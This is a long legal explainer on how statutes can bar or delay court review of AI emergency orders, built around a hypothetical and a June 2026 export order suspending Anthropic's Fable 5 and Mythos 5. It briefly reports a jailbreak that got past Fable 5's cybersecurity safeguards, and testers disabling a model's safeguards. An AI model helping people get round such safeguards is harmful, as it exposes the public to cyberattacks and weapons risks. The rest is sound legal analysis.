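# Statutory Preclusion of Judicial Review for AI Emergency Powers

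## What a preclusion clause does to an emergency order

Judicial review is a court's examination of whether an official decision was lawful, not whether it was wise. In the United States and Britain, a person harmed by a government order can normally ask a court to review it. But when a legislature gives an official a power, the same statute can include a preclusion clause, which removes, delays or relocates judicial review of the official's decisions under that power. Congress has written such clauses for Medicare payments, patents and immigration, among other areas.

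Preclusion now matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to use and propose AI emergency orders, which take effect at once and suspend or restrict the development, release or use of an AI model in response to an urgent danger. The US government issued one in June 2026, an export order on Anthropic's models, and in July members of Congress introduced bills that would create standing powers to issue more. An unlawful order remains unlawful when a preclusion clause bars courts from hearing the case, but the clause changes who can establish the breach, how soon they can do so, and what the developer must do in the meantime.

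### What a court can do to an unlawful order

A court that finds an order unlawful can declare it so, which settles the legal question but leaves officials to act on the ruling. It can also set the order aside, so that nobody has to obey it, or issue an injunction forbidding the official to enforce it, on pain of contempt. Courts usually grant these remedies at the end of a case, but a court can grant a stay near the beginning, suspending the order while its lawfulness is still in dispute.

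In a challenge to an emergency order, a stay is often the remedy that matters most. One of the July bills would cap a first emergency order at 45 days, and a lawsuit can easily take longer. Judges deciding whether to grant a stay consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair, how a stay would affect others, and where the public interest lies. A strong legal argument does not readily make up for weak proof of irreparable harm, according to *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), the federal body that studies agency procedure. A government that has just announced a catastrophic danger will also have ample arguments about the public interest.

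A court can grant none of these remedies without jurisdiction, the legal power to hear a given kind of case. Congress decides what jurisdiction the lower federal courts have. A judge who finds that Congress has withheld it must dismiss the suit without deciding whether the order was lawful.

Anyone suing a federal agency needs four things from Congress: jurisdiction, consent to the suit (the federal government is otherwise immune), a legal right to review, and grounds on which a court may act. Most of this comes from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (the APA), the general law under which courts review most federal agency action. But the Supreme Court held in *Califano v. Sanders* (1977) that the APA does not grant jurisdiction, so challengers rely, as ACUS explains, on a separate statute that lets district courts hear any case arising under federal law. A 1976 amendment to the APA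 gave the government's consent to suits for remedies other than money damages. A drafter who wants to keep the courts away can withdraw any one of these four things, and the consequences depend on which.

### The starting position

The Administrative Procedure Act entitles a person "adversely affected or aggrieved" by agency action to judicial review (5 U.S.C. 702). Final agency action is reviewable where the challenger has no other adequate remedy in a court (section 704). However, the Act's review chapter does not apply to the extent that other "statutes preclude judicial review" (section 701(a)(1)). A neighbouring exception covers action "committed to agency discretion by law", which can put a decision beyond review even if Congress wrote no preclusion clause. Courts read both exceptions against a presumption that review is available, which the Supreme Court set out in *Abbott Laboratories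 v. Gardner* (1967).

Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an agency action is "final" only if it completes the agency's decision-making and either fixes rights or obligations or carries legal consequences. An emergency order backed by fines plainly carries legal consequences, but it is less clear that it completes the agency's decision-making if the official calls it preliminary and promises a fuller decision in six weeks. A legislature can remove the doubt by declaring that a first order is not final, and the developer then has nothing to challenge under the APA until a later order arrives.

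In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that someone challenging an otherwise final agency action under the APA need not appeal within the agency first, unless a statute requires it or the agency's rules both require it and suspend the action during the appeal. An agency that wants its emergency order to take effect immediately cannot suspend it during an appeal, so only Congress can require the developer to go through the agency first.

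The High Court in England and Wales has an inherent common-law power to review whether public bodies act lawfully, and doesn't need a general statute like the APA to grant it. Parliament is sovereign and can restrict that power by statute. A clause meant to exclude the courts altogether is called an ouster clause in Britain, and judges require very clear words before they accept that one has restricted their power.

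### One order and four complaints

Suppose a statute lets an official, the Administrator, suspend the release of any AI model that poses an urgent danger. The Administrator orders a developer to suspend its newest model at once, saying it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and sets a fine of $1 million for every day the developer fails to comply. The developer has four complaints.

1. The facts are wrong. The government's testers had switched off the model's safeguards, and with the safeguards on, the model refuses to help.
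2. The order exceeds the statute. The Administrator may suspend a model's release, but this order also forbids the developer's own staff to use it. Lawyers call this an ultra vires claim, a claim that an official acted outside the powers the statute gives.
3. The order punishes the company for its speech. Its chief executive had criticised the administration a month earlier, and a quieter rival with a similar model received no order. The developer invokes the First Amendment.
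4. The Administrator's office is unconstitutional. The Constitution requires the President to fill an office of this rank with the Senate's consent, and nobody asked the Senate. This is a structural claim: it attacks the office itself, whatever its holder decided in the case.

With no preclusion clause, the developer could file all four claims in one lawsuit in its local federal district court that afternoon and ask for a stay. The factual challenge would be harder to win than the ultra vires claim. Under the APA's "arbitrary and capricious" standard, a court asks whether the Administrator examined the relevant data and rationally connected the findings to the order. It may not substitute its own judgment, and few judges will want to decide a dispute about biological weapons. The ultra vires claim is a question of law, and since the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* deference in 2024, judges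 decide for themselves what an agency's statute means.

The speech claim depends on motive, so the developer will want evidence from outside the Administrator's written reasons, such as emails between officials, and the government will resist handing it over. The structural claim requires no evidence about the model, so the developer could make it even if the model were as dangerous as the Administrator believes. A court can therefore hear the structural claim without reviewing anyone's judgment about the emergency. This helps explain why a legislature might bar courts from hearing factual disputes but still allow challenges to the structure of the Administrator's office.

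### Six kinds of clause

ACUS's *Sourcebook of Federal Judicial Review Statutes* covers more than 650 statutory provisions on how courts review agency rules and orders. *Measuring the Legislative Design of Judicial Review of Agency Actions* (McCann, Shipan and Wang, 2021) codes such provisions in significant American statutes from 1947 to 2016 and sorts them by subject: whether review is available, its time limits, which court hears the case, the scope of review, and who may sue. The scheme includes provisions that widen review as well as those that narrow it. For a developer under an emergency order, it is more useful to sort clauses by what they take away, which gives six kinds.

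The mildest-looking clause is an *exemption from the APA*. The Export Controls Act of 2018 provides that functions under the act "shall not be subject to" certain sections of title 5 of the U.S. Code, with narrow exceptions. Those sections include 701 through 706, the entire review chapter, though the exemption does not mention courts or jurisdiction. The developer loses the APA's right to review and its "arbitrary and capricious" standard, but the general grant of jurisdiction over federal cases remains, so there is room to argue about what a court may still hear. An exemption's effect depends on which sections it lists. The one for regulations under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, lists only sections 551 through 559 as it appears in the U.S. Code. Those sections govern how agencies make decisions, so the exemption does not cover the review chapter.

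A *total bar* is blunter. When the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares a public health emergency, or a credible risk of one, the declaration can shield the makers of vaccines and other countermeasures from lawsuits. No federal or state court has jurisdiction to review the Secretary's action, "whether by mandamus or otherwise" (42 U.S.C. 247d-6d(b)(7)). Mandamus is a court order compelling an official to perform a duty, and "or otherwise" covers every other means of review. A more common wording is that there "shall be no administrative or judicial review" of a decision.

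Scholars long described total bars on judicial review as rare. Dolbow (2024), in *Barring Judicial Review*, searched the U.S. Code for six standard phrases and found at least 190 such provisions in 126 statutes, 63 of them in Medicare. These provisions are weaker precedent for AI emergency orders than their number suggests, because about 85 percent protect what Dolbow calls internal management decisions, such as how an agency spends money, sets priorities and handles personnel. Such decisions often place no binding obligation on any particular company, whereas an order telling one named developer to withdraw a product, under daily fines, does. The closer precedents are the 21 provisions in fields where courts have traditionally deferred to the executive, such as national security and immigration.

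*Channeling* requires a challenger to go through an agency's own procedure before going to a named court. Congress used it for workplace disputes involving its own employees. Under the U.S. Code's *Other judicial review prohibited* (2 U.S.C. 1410), actions under that scheme "shall not be subject to judicial review" except as three neighbouring sections expressly authorise. In the hypothetical, the developer would have to take its complaints to a hearing officer in the Administrator's own agency before a judge could hear them. That is awkward for all four complaints and especially odd for the last, because the hearing officer would be considering whether the Administrator's office is constitutional.

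A *delay* clause allows judicial review, but only later. In the standard American example, the Environmental Protection Agency can order a company to clean up a site polluted with hazardous waste. The statute, as quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, withdraws jurisdiction "to review any order issued under section 9606(a)" except in five kinds of later action. Under the U.S. Code, one of the five is a suit to recover cleanup costs. A company that objects as soon as it receives an order generally has to wait for one of those actions.

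Delaying judicial review is less severe on paper than barring it, but a 45-day delay can still do the AI developer serious financial harm. Keeping the model running during that time exposes it to $45 million in fines. If it obeys the order, it loses 45 days of business, and winning later under the APA will not bring the money back, because the government's consent to suit under that statute does not extend to damages.

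An *exclusive forum* clause sends every challenge to a kind of order to one court. Ordinarily, as McCann and colleagues note, a challenger sues in the federal district where it lives or works and has six years to do so. Congress can change both the court and the deadline. Under the U.S. Code, challenges to regulations issued under the hazardous-waste statute go to the appeals court for the District of Columbia. A general statute covering orders of several other agencies gives challengers only 60 days to file. A judge can still hear all four of the developer's complaints, but the developer loses its choice of court and, where the deadline is short, much of its time to prepare.

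The last kind is the *collateral bar*, a rule that someone prosecuted or fined for disobeying an order may not argue in defence that the order was unlawful. By default, section 703 of the APA lets a defendant contest agency action in the enforcement case itself, unless the law had already provided a "prior, adequate, and exclusive opportunity" for review. A legislature can impose the bar without those conditions. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill published by the office of Rep. Trahan, provides that the "validity of a final order may not be reexamined" in an enforcement action. With a collateral bar in place, the developer has to bring its own case, in the right court and on time. It cannot keep the model running, wait for the government to sue, and then defend itself by proving the Administrator wrong.

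Drafters often combine these clauses, and the combination can be harsher than any one clause alone. An exclusive forum with a 60-day limit is an inconvenience to a well-advised company. If the statute also includes a collateral bar, a developer that misses the deadline must keep paying fines under an order that no court will ever review. If the statute also delays review, the developer must obey the order or pay the fines before its only period for suing begins.

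## Exempting an agency from ordinary review: the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models rests on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (the relevant part is also called the Export Controls Act), which exempts the Commerce Department from the APA but does not bar suits in any court. The exemption would still have removed most of Anthropic's grounds for complaint.

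### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of Claude Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block cybersecurity tasks. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials to report a "jailbreak", a way around those safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details.

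The 90-minute deadline passed with the models still available. At 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a letter from the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) treats the 90-minute deadline as a term of this directive, but Axios' timeline places it in the earlier phone call. The difference matters for judicial review because a company would struggle to persuade a court that a phone call was final agency action. The letter, however, plainly had legal consequences because Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience, as Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported.

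Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quoted the passage. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic complied but objected publicly that the government should block unsafe models only through a fair and transparent statutory process.

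Anthropic also negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations and to Anthropic's foreign employees. In the same letter, he reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, ending the order after 18 days. DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

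### A licence requirement by private letter

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at Commerce, can change the rules for everyone by publishing a regulation. It can also use a private letter like this one to inform a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the requirement binds at once. BIS does not have to publish a proposal or take comments first.

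BIS had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented because it reached every foreign national in the world. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it to (S&P Global, 2026).

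Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a Commerce regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. This regulation fits the order poorly, because the order also kept the models from a Canadian working in Canada.

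### What the exemption takes away

Section 4821(a) of the Act exempts "the functions exercised" under it from the APA's chapter on judicial review. It also exempts them from section 553, which normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it.

The loss of the review chapter is the more serious of the two for a developer, because the exemption removes the right to a rational explanation from the agency. In an ordinary APA case, Anthropic could have demanded the record behind the order and asked a judge whether the order made sense. Commerce would have had to explain to the court why officials restricted Fable when, as Anthropic said, other public models could find the same minor software flaws.

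The exemption also removes the government's consent to be sued under section 702 of the APA. Challengers can still bring an older kind of lawsuit, which asks a court to use its equitable powers to stop an official who is acting without legal authority. The Supreme Court allowed one against a postmaster in *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902). In *Larson v. Domestic & Foreign Commerce Corp.* (1949), it explained that the government's immunity does not protect an official who exceeds statutory powers or violates the Constitution.

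Constitutional claims survive because the export statute does not clearly bar them. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to read a statute as barring constitutional claims unless Congress had made that intention clear. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026) relies on *Webster* to argue that companies can still bring constitutional claims against BIS. Ultra vires claims also survive, but in a much weaker form than under the APA.

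### How narrow ultra vires review is

The D.C. Circuit explained the standard in two export cases in July 2022. The first came from FedEx. BIS had accused the courier of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to restricted recipients in France and Pakistan, and FedEx settled for $500,000. It then sued over the department's position that a company can be liable for aiding an export violation without knowing about it. Judge Millett (2022), in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, set out three conditions for an ultra vires claim:

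1. Congress has not expressly barred all judicial review.
2. The challenger has no other way to get its statutory claim reviewed.
3. The agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

The government conceded the first two. The export statute withdraws only APA review and puts no other procedure in its place. FedEx argued that the court should therefore apply something close to ordinary review. Millett refused because that would have given FedEx the APA lawsuit that Congress had taken away. FedEx could not win by showing an ordinary mistake about the law or the facts, and it lost.

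Eleven days later the same court ruled against Changji Esquel, a company with a spinning mill in Xinjiang. Citing alleged forced labour, Commerce had put it on a list of foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. The statute requires the Secretary to keep this list to further certain policies, such as stopping terrorism and weapons proliferation, but these do not include protecting human rights. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, Judge Katsas (2022) accepted that the provision on the list did not authorise the listing. But the provision did not prohibit the listing either, and elsewhere the Act lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out its purposes, so long as no law forbids it. In effect, Changji had to find a provision in the statute that prohibited the listing, and it had not found one.

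The Supreme Court was just as strict in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a landowning company challenged a federal licence to store spent nuclear fuel in the west of the state. The statute allowed only parties to the licensing proceeding to seek review, and neither had become one, so they argued that the licence was ultra vires. The Court rejected their challenge by six votes to three. It confined ultra vires review to cases where an agency acts entirely in excess of its powers and contrary to a specific prohibition, and warned that a looser test would make it easy to avoid the limits Congress puts on judicial review. It also quoted the D.C. Circuit's description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

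Texas had another problem that Anthropic would not have had. The Supreme Court held that ultra vires review is unavailable to people who had an adequate alternative, and the nuclear statute provided one by offering a route to court. The export statute offers no such route, so a developer under an export order can at least get its ultra vires claim heard. To win, it must still show that the order violated a specific prohibition.

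The exemption is also more valuable to the government now than when Congress passed it in 2018. A company suing under the APA then often had to overcome *Chevron* deference, so losing APA review mattered less. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, but a company whose regulator is exempt from the APA does not benefit from the change.

### Is access to a model an export?

The strongest legal objection to the June order was that Anthropic had not been exporting anything. Export regulations cover sending an item out of the country and "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to foreigners inside the United States. A Fable user in Paris types a question and gets an answer, but the model stays on a server. The user does not receive its source code or its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up.

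Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* supports the objection with the bureau's past positions. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. The regulations also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Mayer Brown adds three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

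The government could reply that access to a model may leak some of its technology, because a rival laboratory can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Rozenshtein points out that some answers might themselves be controlled "technology" if they contain the information someone needs to develop a restricted item such as a cyberweapon. That argument supports restricting some dangerous outputs much better than it supports banning all foreign use. A court that read the statute in the ordinary way, without deferring to Commerce, could well have ruled against the order.

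Most of the same evidence carries little weight under ultra vires review. The 2016 rule, the definition of a release and the advisory opinions all come from the agency itself, and Katsas doubted that an agency's action can be ultra vires because it breaks the agency's own regulations. He also gave no weight to an unenacted bill, though both houses of Congress had passed versions of it. The remaining evidence is the statute, which defines exports in terms that fit remote access poorly but does not expressly forbid Commerce to control it. The statute also contains the "any other action" clause that defeated Changji's claim, and courts are more deferential to the executive on national security.

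A challenger could answer that this is a different kind of error from the one in *Changji*. If remote access is not an export, Commerce was regulating something outside export law, and the D.C. Circuit allows ultra vires claims over errors that are "jurisdictional or nearly so". But the error also has to be obvious, and the government's reading is at least arguable, so the claim would probably have failed.

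A procedural claim looks more promising. In a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the "interagency and public notice process" that, in their reading, the Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. If that process is mandatory, skipping it violates a direct command, and Kessler's testimony suggests that Commerce skipped at least the interagency part. Commerce could respond that Congress authorised "interim" controls so that the department could act before completing a long process.

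For comparison, Dong cites an unmistakable prohibition in the same Act, that "no fee may be charged" for considering an export licence, and argues that it makes the administration's demand for a share of Nvidia's chip revenue open to challenge. A legislature that wants an exempt agency to respect a limit should state it just as clearly.

### Legion's lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers were Canadians working from Canada.

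Legion asked the court to set the order aside and sought a preliminary injunction, which would have worked like a stay. According to the summary of the complaint in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the APA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a sanctions statute. Each claim had a difficulty. The Export Control Reform Act claim had to meet the ultra vires standard, and the APA claim had to overcome the exemption. IEEPA clearly prohibits the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued that Fable and its answers qualified, but Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA.

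Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case before any judge had ruled on it. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the company's lawyers, reported the dismissal on 31 July. The federal government normally has 60 days to answer a complaint, so its answer was not yet due.

### When the order ends before the case

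If Legion had continued, the government would have asked the court to dismiss the case as moot. Federal courts may decide only live disputes, and after 30 June there was no order left to suspend or set aside. A claim for money can keep a case alive after the conduct has stopped, but the government's immunity generally rules out such a claim here. Any emergency order that lasts a few weeks raises the same problem.

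Two doctrines can keep such a case from being dismissed as moot. Under the first, a defendant's voluntary decision to stop the challenged conduct does not by itself make the case moot. Otherwise, the government could withdraw an order whenever it feared losing and reissue it later. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had taken an American citizen off the No Fly List and declared that they would not put him back on it based on the information they had at the time. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the case was not moot. The government had to show that the conduct could not reasonably be expected to recur, and a promise tied to current information did not show that.

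The other exception covers disputes "capable of repetition, yet evading review". It dates to *Southern Pacific Terminal Co. v. ICC* (1911), a case about a two-year order from a federal railway regulator. The order must end before a court can fully review it, and there must be a reasonable expectation that the same challenger will face the same action again. The Court has treated two years as too short for full review, so 18 days easily meets the first requirement.

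Recurrence is harder to show, though Anthropic would have had a much stronger case than Legion. While the controls were still partly in force, Lutnick had reserved the right to tighten them again. In July, after the controls had ended, Kessler warned at the House hearing that the bureau still had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers who stay out of the government's voluntary pre-release review, S&P Global reported. Anthropic keeps releasing powerful models and is an obvious candidate for another letter. Legion would have had to show that the next letter would affect a model it depended on and that its Canadian staff would lose access again. The government could also have argued that Anthropic's new security commitments made a repeat unlikely.

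Even if a challenger wins this argument, the ruling would help only against future orders, because it would come perhaps a year after the models came back. To shorten this order, the challenger needs a preliminary injunction within days, which means persuading a judge that it will probably win, as Changji failed to do.

### The four complaints under the exemption

If the hypothetical Administrator from the previous section worked under the same exemption, the developer could no longer rely on its factual complaint that the testers had switched off the safeguards. Anthropic's public objections were also mostly factual. It said that the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way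 out of line" with it. Even if all of that was right, it would show only an error of fact, and Millett held that such errors are not enough.

The success of the ultra vires complaint depends on how the drafter phrased the limit. The hypothetical Administrator may suspend a model's release but has also banned the developer's own staff from using it. If the statute says only that the Administrator "may suspend release", the developer is in Changji's position and will probably lose. If it says that the Administrator "may not restrict internal use", the developer should win. In the real case, the staff ban was, if anything, the easier part of the order to defend, because employees who work directly with a model's weights have access to the technology itself.

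The speech complaint survives, and the court would apply the ordinary constitutional test to it. Anthropic had facts to support such a complaint. It was already in litigation with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. But an administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which, if true, is an innocent explanation for singling out one company. To rebut that explanation, the developer would need internal emails, and a court is unlikely to order officials to hand those over in the first few days.

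The structural complaint also survives, but it would not have helped Anthropic, because Lutnick signed the letter himself and the Senate had confirmed him.

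## Clauses that bar all review in the United States

A total bar goes further than the export exemption because it removes the courts' jurisdiction as well as the APA's right to review. Read literally, a clause saying "no court shall have jurisdiction to review" an emergency order would bar all four of the hypothetical developer's complaints from the outset.

American judges rarely take a clause barring all review literally. They ask whether Congress meant to bar the kind of claim before them, and they require more explicit wording when the claim rests on the Constitution. They need not decide whether Congress had the power to bar the claim unless the wording is explicit enough, and the Supreme Court has mostly avoided that question.

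### The presumption of review

Judges presume that Congress wants courts to review what officials do. The Supreme Court stated this presumption most fully in *Bowen v. Michigan Academy of Family Physicians* (1986). Family doctors who lacked a specialist certificate sued over a Medicare regulation that grouped them with chiropractors and dentists for payment purposes. The government argued that Congress had barred review of every question affecting the amount of these benefits. Justice Stevens held that Congress had barred review only of disputes over the amount due on a particular claim, which private insurers settled, so the doctors could challenge the method of calculation. He quoted a 1945 Senate report warning that statutes without review would be "blank checks" for officials.

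The presumption of judicial review is overcome by specific statutory language, specific legislative history, or a statutory design that implies Congress wanted no review. The Court often says it needs "clear and convincing evidence", but it admitted in *Bowen* that it had never applied that phrase as a strict standard of proof. In practice, the presumption decides cases where Congress's intent is in real doubt.

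In *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), two men deported after drug crimes had asked to reopen their cases long after the deadline, and the immigration board found that they had not been diligent enough to deserve an extension. The statute let courts consider only "constitutional claims or questions of law". Nobody disputed the facts, so the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether applying a legal standard to agreed facts is a question of law. The phrase could reasonably be read either way, and Justice Breyer's opinion for the Court chose the reading that allowed review.

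In *Patel v. Garland* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that courts could not review a factual finding that made Pankajkumar Patel ineligible for a green card. Patel, who had lived in the United States for nearly 30 years, had ticked a box on a Georgia driver's licence form wrongly stating that he was a citizen. An immigration judge did not believe that this was a mistake. The statute barred review of "any judgment regarding the granting of relief", with an exception for legal and constitutional questions but none for facts. Patel and the government both told the Court that judges could still review the finding, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to argue that they could not. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that the text was clear, so the Court had "no reason to resort to the presumption" in favour of judicial review. Justice Gorsuch objected in dissent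 that an agency could now deport someone over an obvious factual error and no court could hear the case.

The closest authority for an AI emergency bar is a more recent case. Temporary Protected Status lets people stay in the United States while their home countries are dangerous. The Trump administration ended it for Haiti and Syria, and people from both countries sued. The statute provides that "There is no judicial review of any determination" by the Homeland Security Secretary about designating a country or ending its designation, as quoted in the *Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), a government court filing. In June the Supreme Court ruled for the government in *Mullin v. Doe* (2026). The clause bars all non-constitutional claims related to a decision to end a country's status, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Mullin v. Doe* (2026).

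The immigration lawyer Guttentag (2026), in *Sanitized and Unreviewable*, called the *Mullin* ruling a blow to judicial review of unlawful administrative action. The ruling makes the family doctors' argument harder to use, because the clause covers any determination "with respect to" a designation and so leaves less room to separate the decision from the way the Secretary reached it. The government thinks the ruling applies beyond immigration. On 13 July, 18 days after the decision, it cited *Mullin* to a Maryland court hearing a suit by the drug company AstraZeneca against the health secretary.

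### Constitutional claims need an explicit bar

A clause that plainly bars judicial review may still allow constitutional claims. The rule began with *Johnson v. Robison* (1974), a U.S. Supreme Court case about veterans' benefits. William Robison, a conscientious objector who had done civilian service instead of military service, argued that the statute denying him veterans' educational benefits was unconstitutional. A preclusion clause made the Veterans Administration's decisions "on any question of law or fact" final and withdrew the courts' jurisdiction to review them. The Court held that the clause protected only decisions the agency made under the statute. Because Robison was challenging a decision of Congress, the Court heard his claims, but it rejected them on the merits.

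That reasoning protects a challenge to an AI statute better than a challenge to an order issued under it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Webster v. Doe* (1988) extended the protection to challenges to an official's own decision. A CIA electronics technician had told a security officer that he was gay, and the Director dismissed him. The statute allowed a dismissal whenever the Director "shall deem" it necessary or advisable for the country. Chief Justice Rehnquist held that those words gave judges no standard for reviewing the decision, so the APA claims failed. The technician could still argue that his dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly said otherwise. The CIA warned that such a case would mean "rummaging around" in its affairs. Rehnquist answered that a trial judge could control what evidence each side had to hand over.

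Two justices would have barred the constitutional claims as well. Justice Scalia could not see how a decision could be both unreviewable and reviewable for constitutional defects. Justice O'Connor thought Congress could keep the lower federal courts out of this field because control of intelligence secrets comes from the President's constitutional powers over foreign relations. A government defending an AI order on national security grounds would probably use O'Connor's argument.

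*Webster* leaves open how explicit a clause must be, since the CIA statute did not mention courts. The clause in *Mullin* did mention judicial review, but the Court still considered the one constitutional claim before it instead of dismissing it for lack of jurisdiction. Mealey's *High Court* (2026) reported that the Court found the claim "will likely fail". General words about "no judicial review" therefore do not seem to be enough to exclude constitutional claims, and a drafter who wants to exclude them should name them.

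The Supreme Court has recently returned to the veterans' clause, which Congress rewrote in 1988. Floyd Johnson, a disabled veteran, receives reduced benefits while he serves up to 40 years in prison (Kime, 2026, *Supreme Court hears incarcerated veteran's case challenging process for VA claims appeals*). He wants a district court to decide whether the statute reducing them is constitutional. His lawyers argue that the new clause kept the wording that decided *Robison*, and that the veterans' appeals board, where the government wants him to begin, has no power to hold a statute unconstitutional (Anand, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Brief for Petitioner*). The justices appeared split at the argument on 5 October, according to Law360's *Justices Mull Courts' Authority To Hear Vets' Benefits Suit*. Even if Johnson loses, the Court would not be endorsing a total bar on review, because a specialist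 appeals court could still hear his claim at the end of the process.

### How far Congress can go

If Congress expressly barred constitutional claims, it could point to its power over the federal courts' jurisdiction. Article III of the Constitution creates only the Supreme Court and lets Congress decide whether to create lower federal courts. The Supreme Court held in *Sheldon v. Sill* (1850) that Congress may give those lower courts as little jurisdiction as it likes. Congress can also make exceptions to the Supreme Court's power to hear appeals. The Court dismissed the appeal in *Ex parte McCardle* (1869) because Congress had repealed the statute that authorized it, even though the justices had already heard argument.

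In *United States v. Klein* (1872), the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to bar judicial review. During the Civil War, the government had seized and sold a Southerner's cotton. A statute promised the proceeds to owners who had stayed loyal, and the Court had already held that a presidential pardon was enough to qualify. Congress then passed a law that made the pardon proof of disloyalty and required courts to dismiss any claim that relied on one. The Court struck the law down because Congress had used its control over jurisdiction to dictate what judges must conclude from a piece of evidence, rather than simply closing the courts to a class of cases.

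*Klein* has proved hard to use against a clause that only orders dismissal. David Patchak sued to stop a casino near his home in Michigan, arguing that the government had no power to take the land into trust for a tribe. While the suit was pending, Congress passed a law providing that any action relating to that land "shall be promptly dismissed". The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Patchak v. Zinke* (2018), though no rationale won a majority. Four justices held that removing jurisdiction changes the law, which Congress may do even in the middle of a case. Two more upheld it because the government can withdraw its consent to be sued. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting with two others, thought that Congress had picked the winner of one lawsuit. A flat bar on suits over AI orders would pass both tests used by the six justices who upheld the law. A clause that let courts hear the suits but required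 them to treat the Administrator's finding of danger as proof that the order was lawful would be closer to the law struck down in *Klein*.

The Fifth Amendment gives a company a stronger objection, because it forbids the government to take property without due process of law. In *Battaglia v. General Motors* (1948), the federal appeals court in New York said that Congress may not use its control over jurisdiction to avoid that guarantee, although the court upheld the statute in that case. Due process requires less in an emergency. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let city officials seize and destroy, without a prior hearing, food that they thought was rotten, but it relied on the owner's right to sue them afterwards. A clause that bars all review removes that later suit, which justified letting the officials act first.

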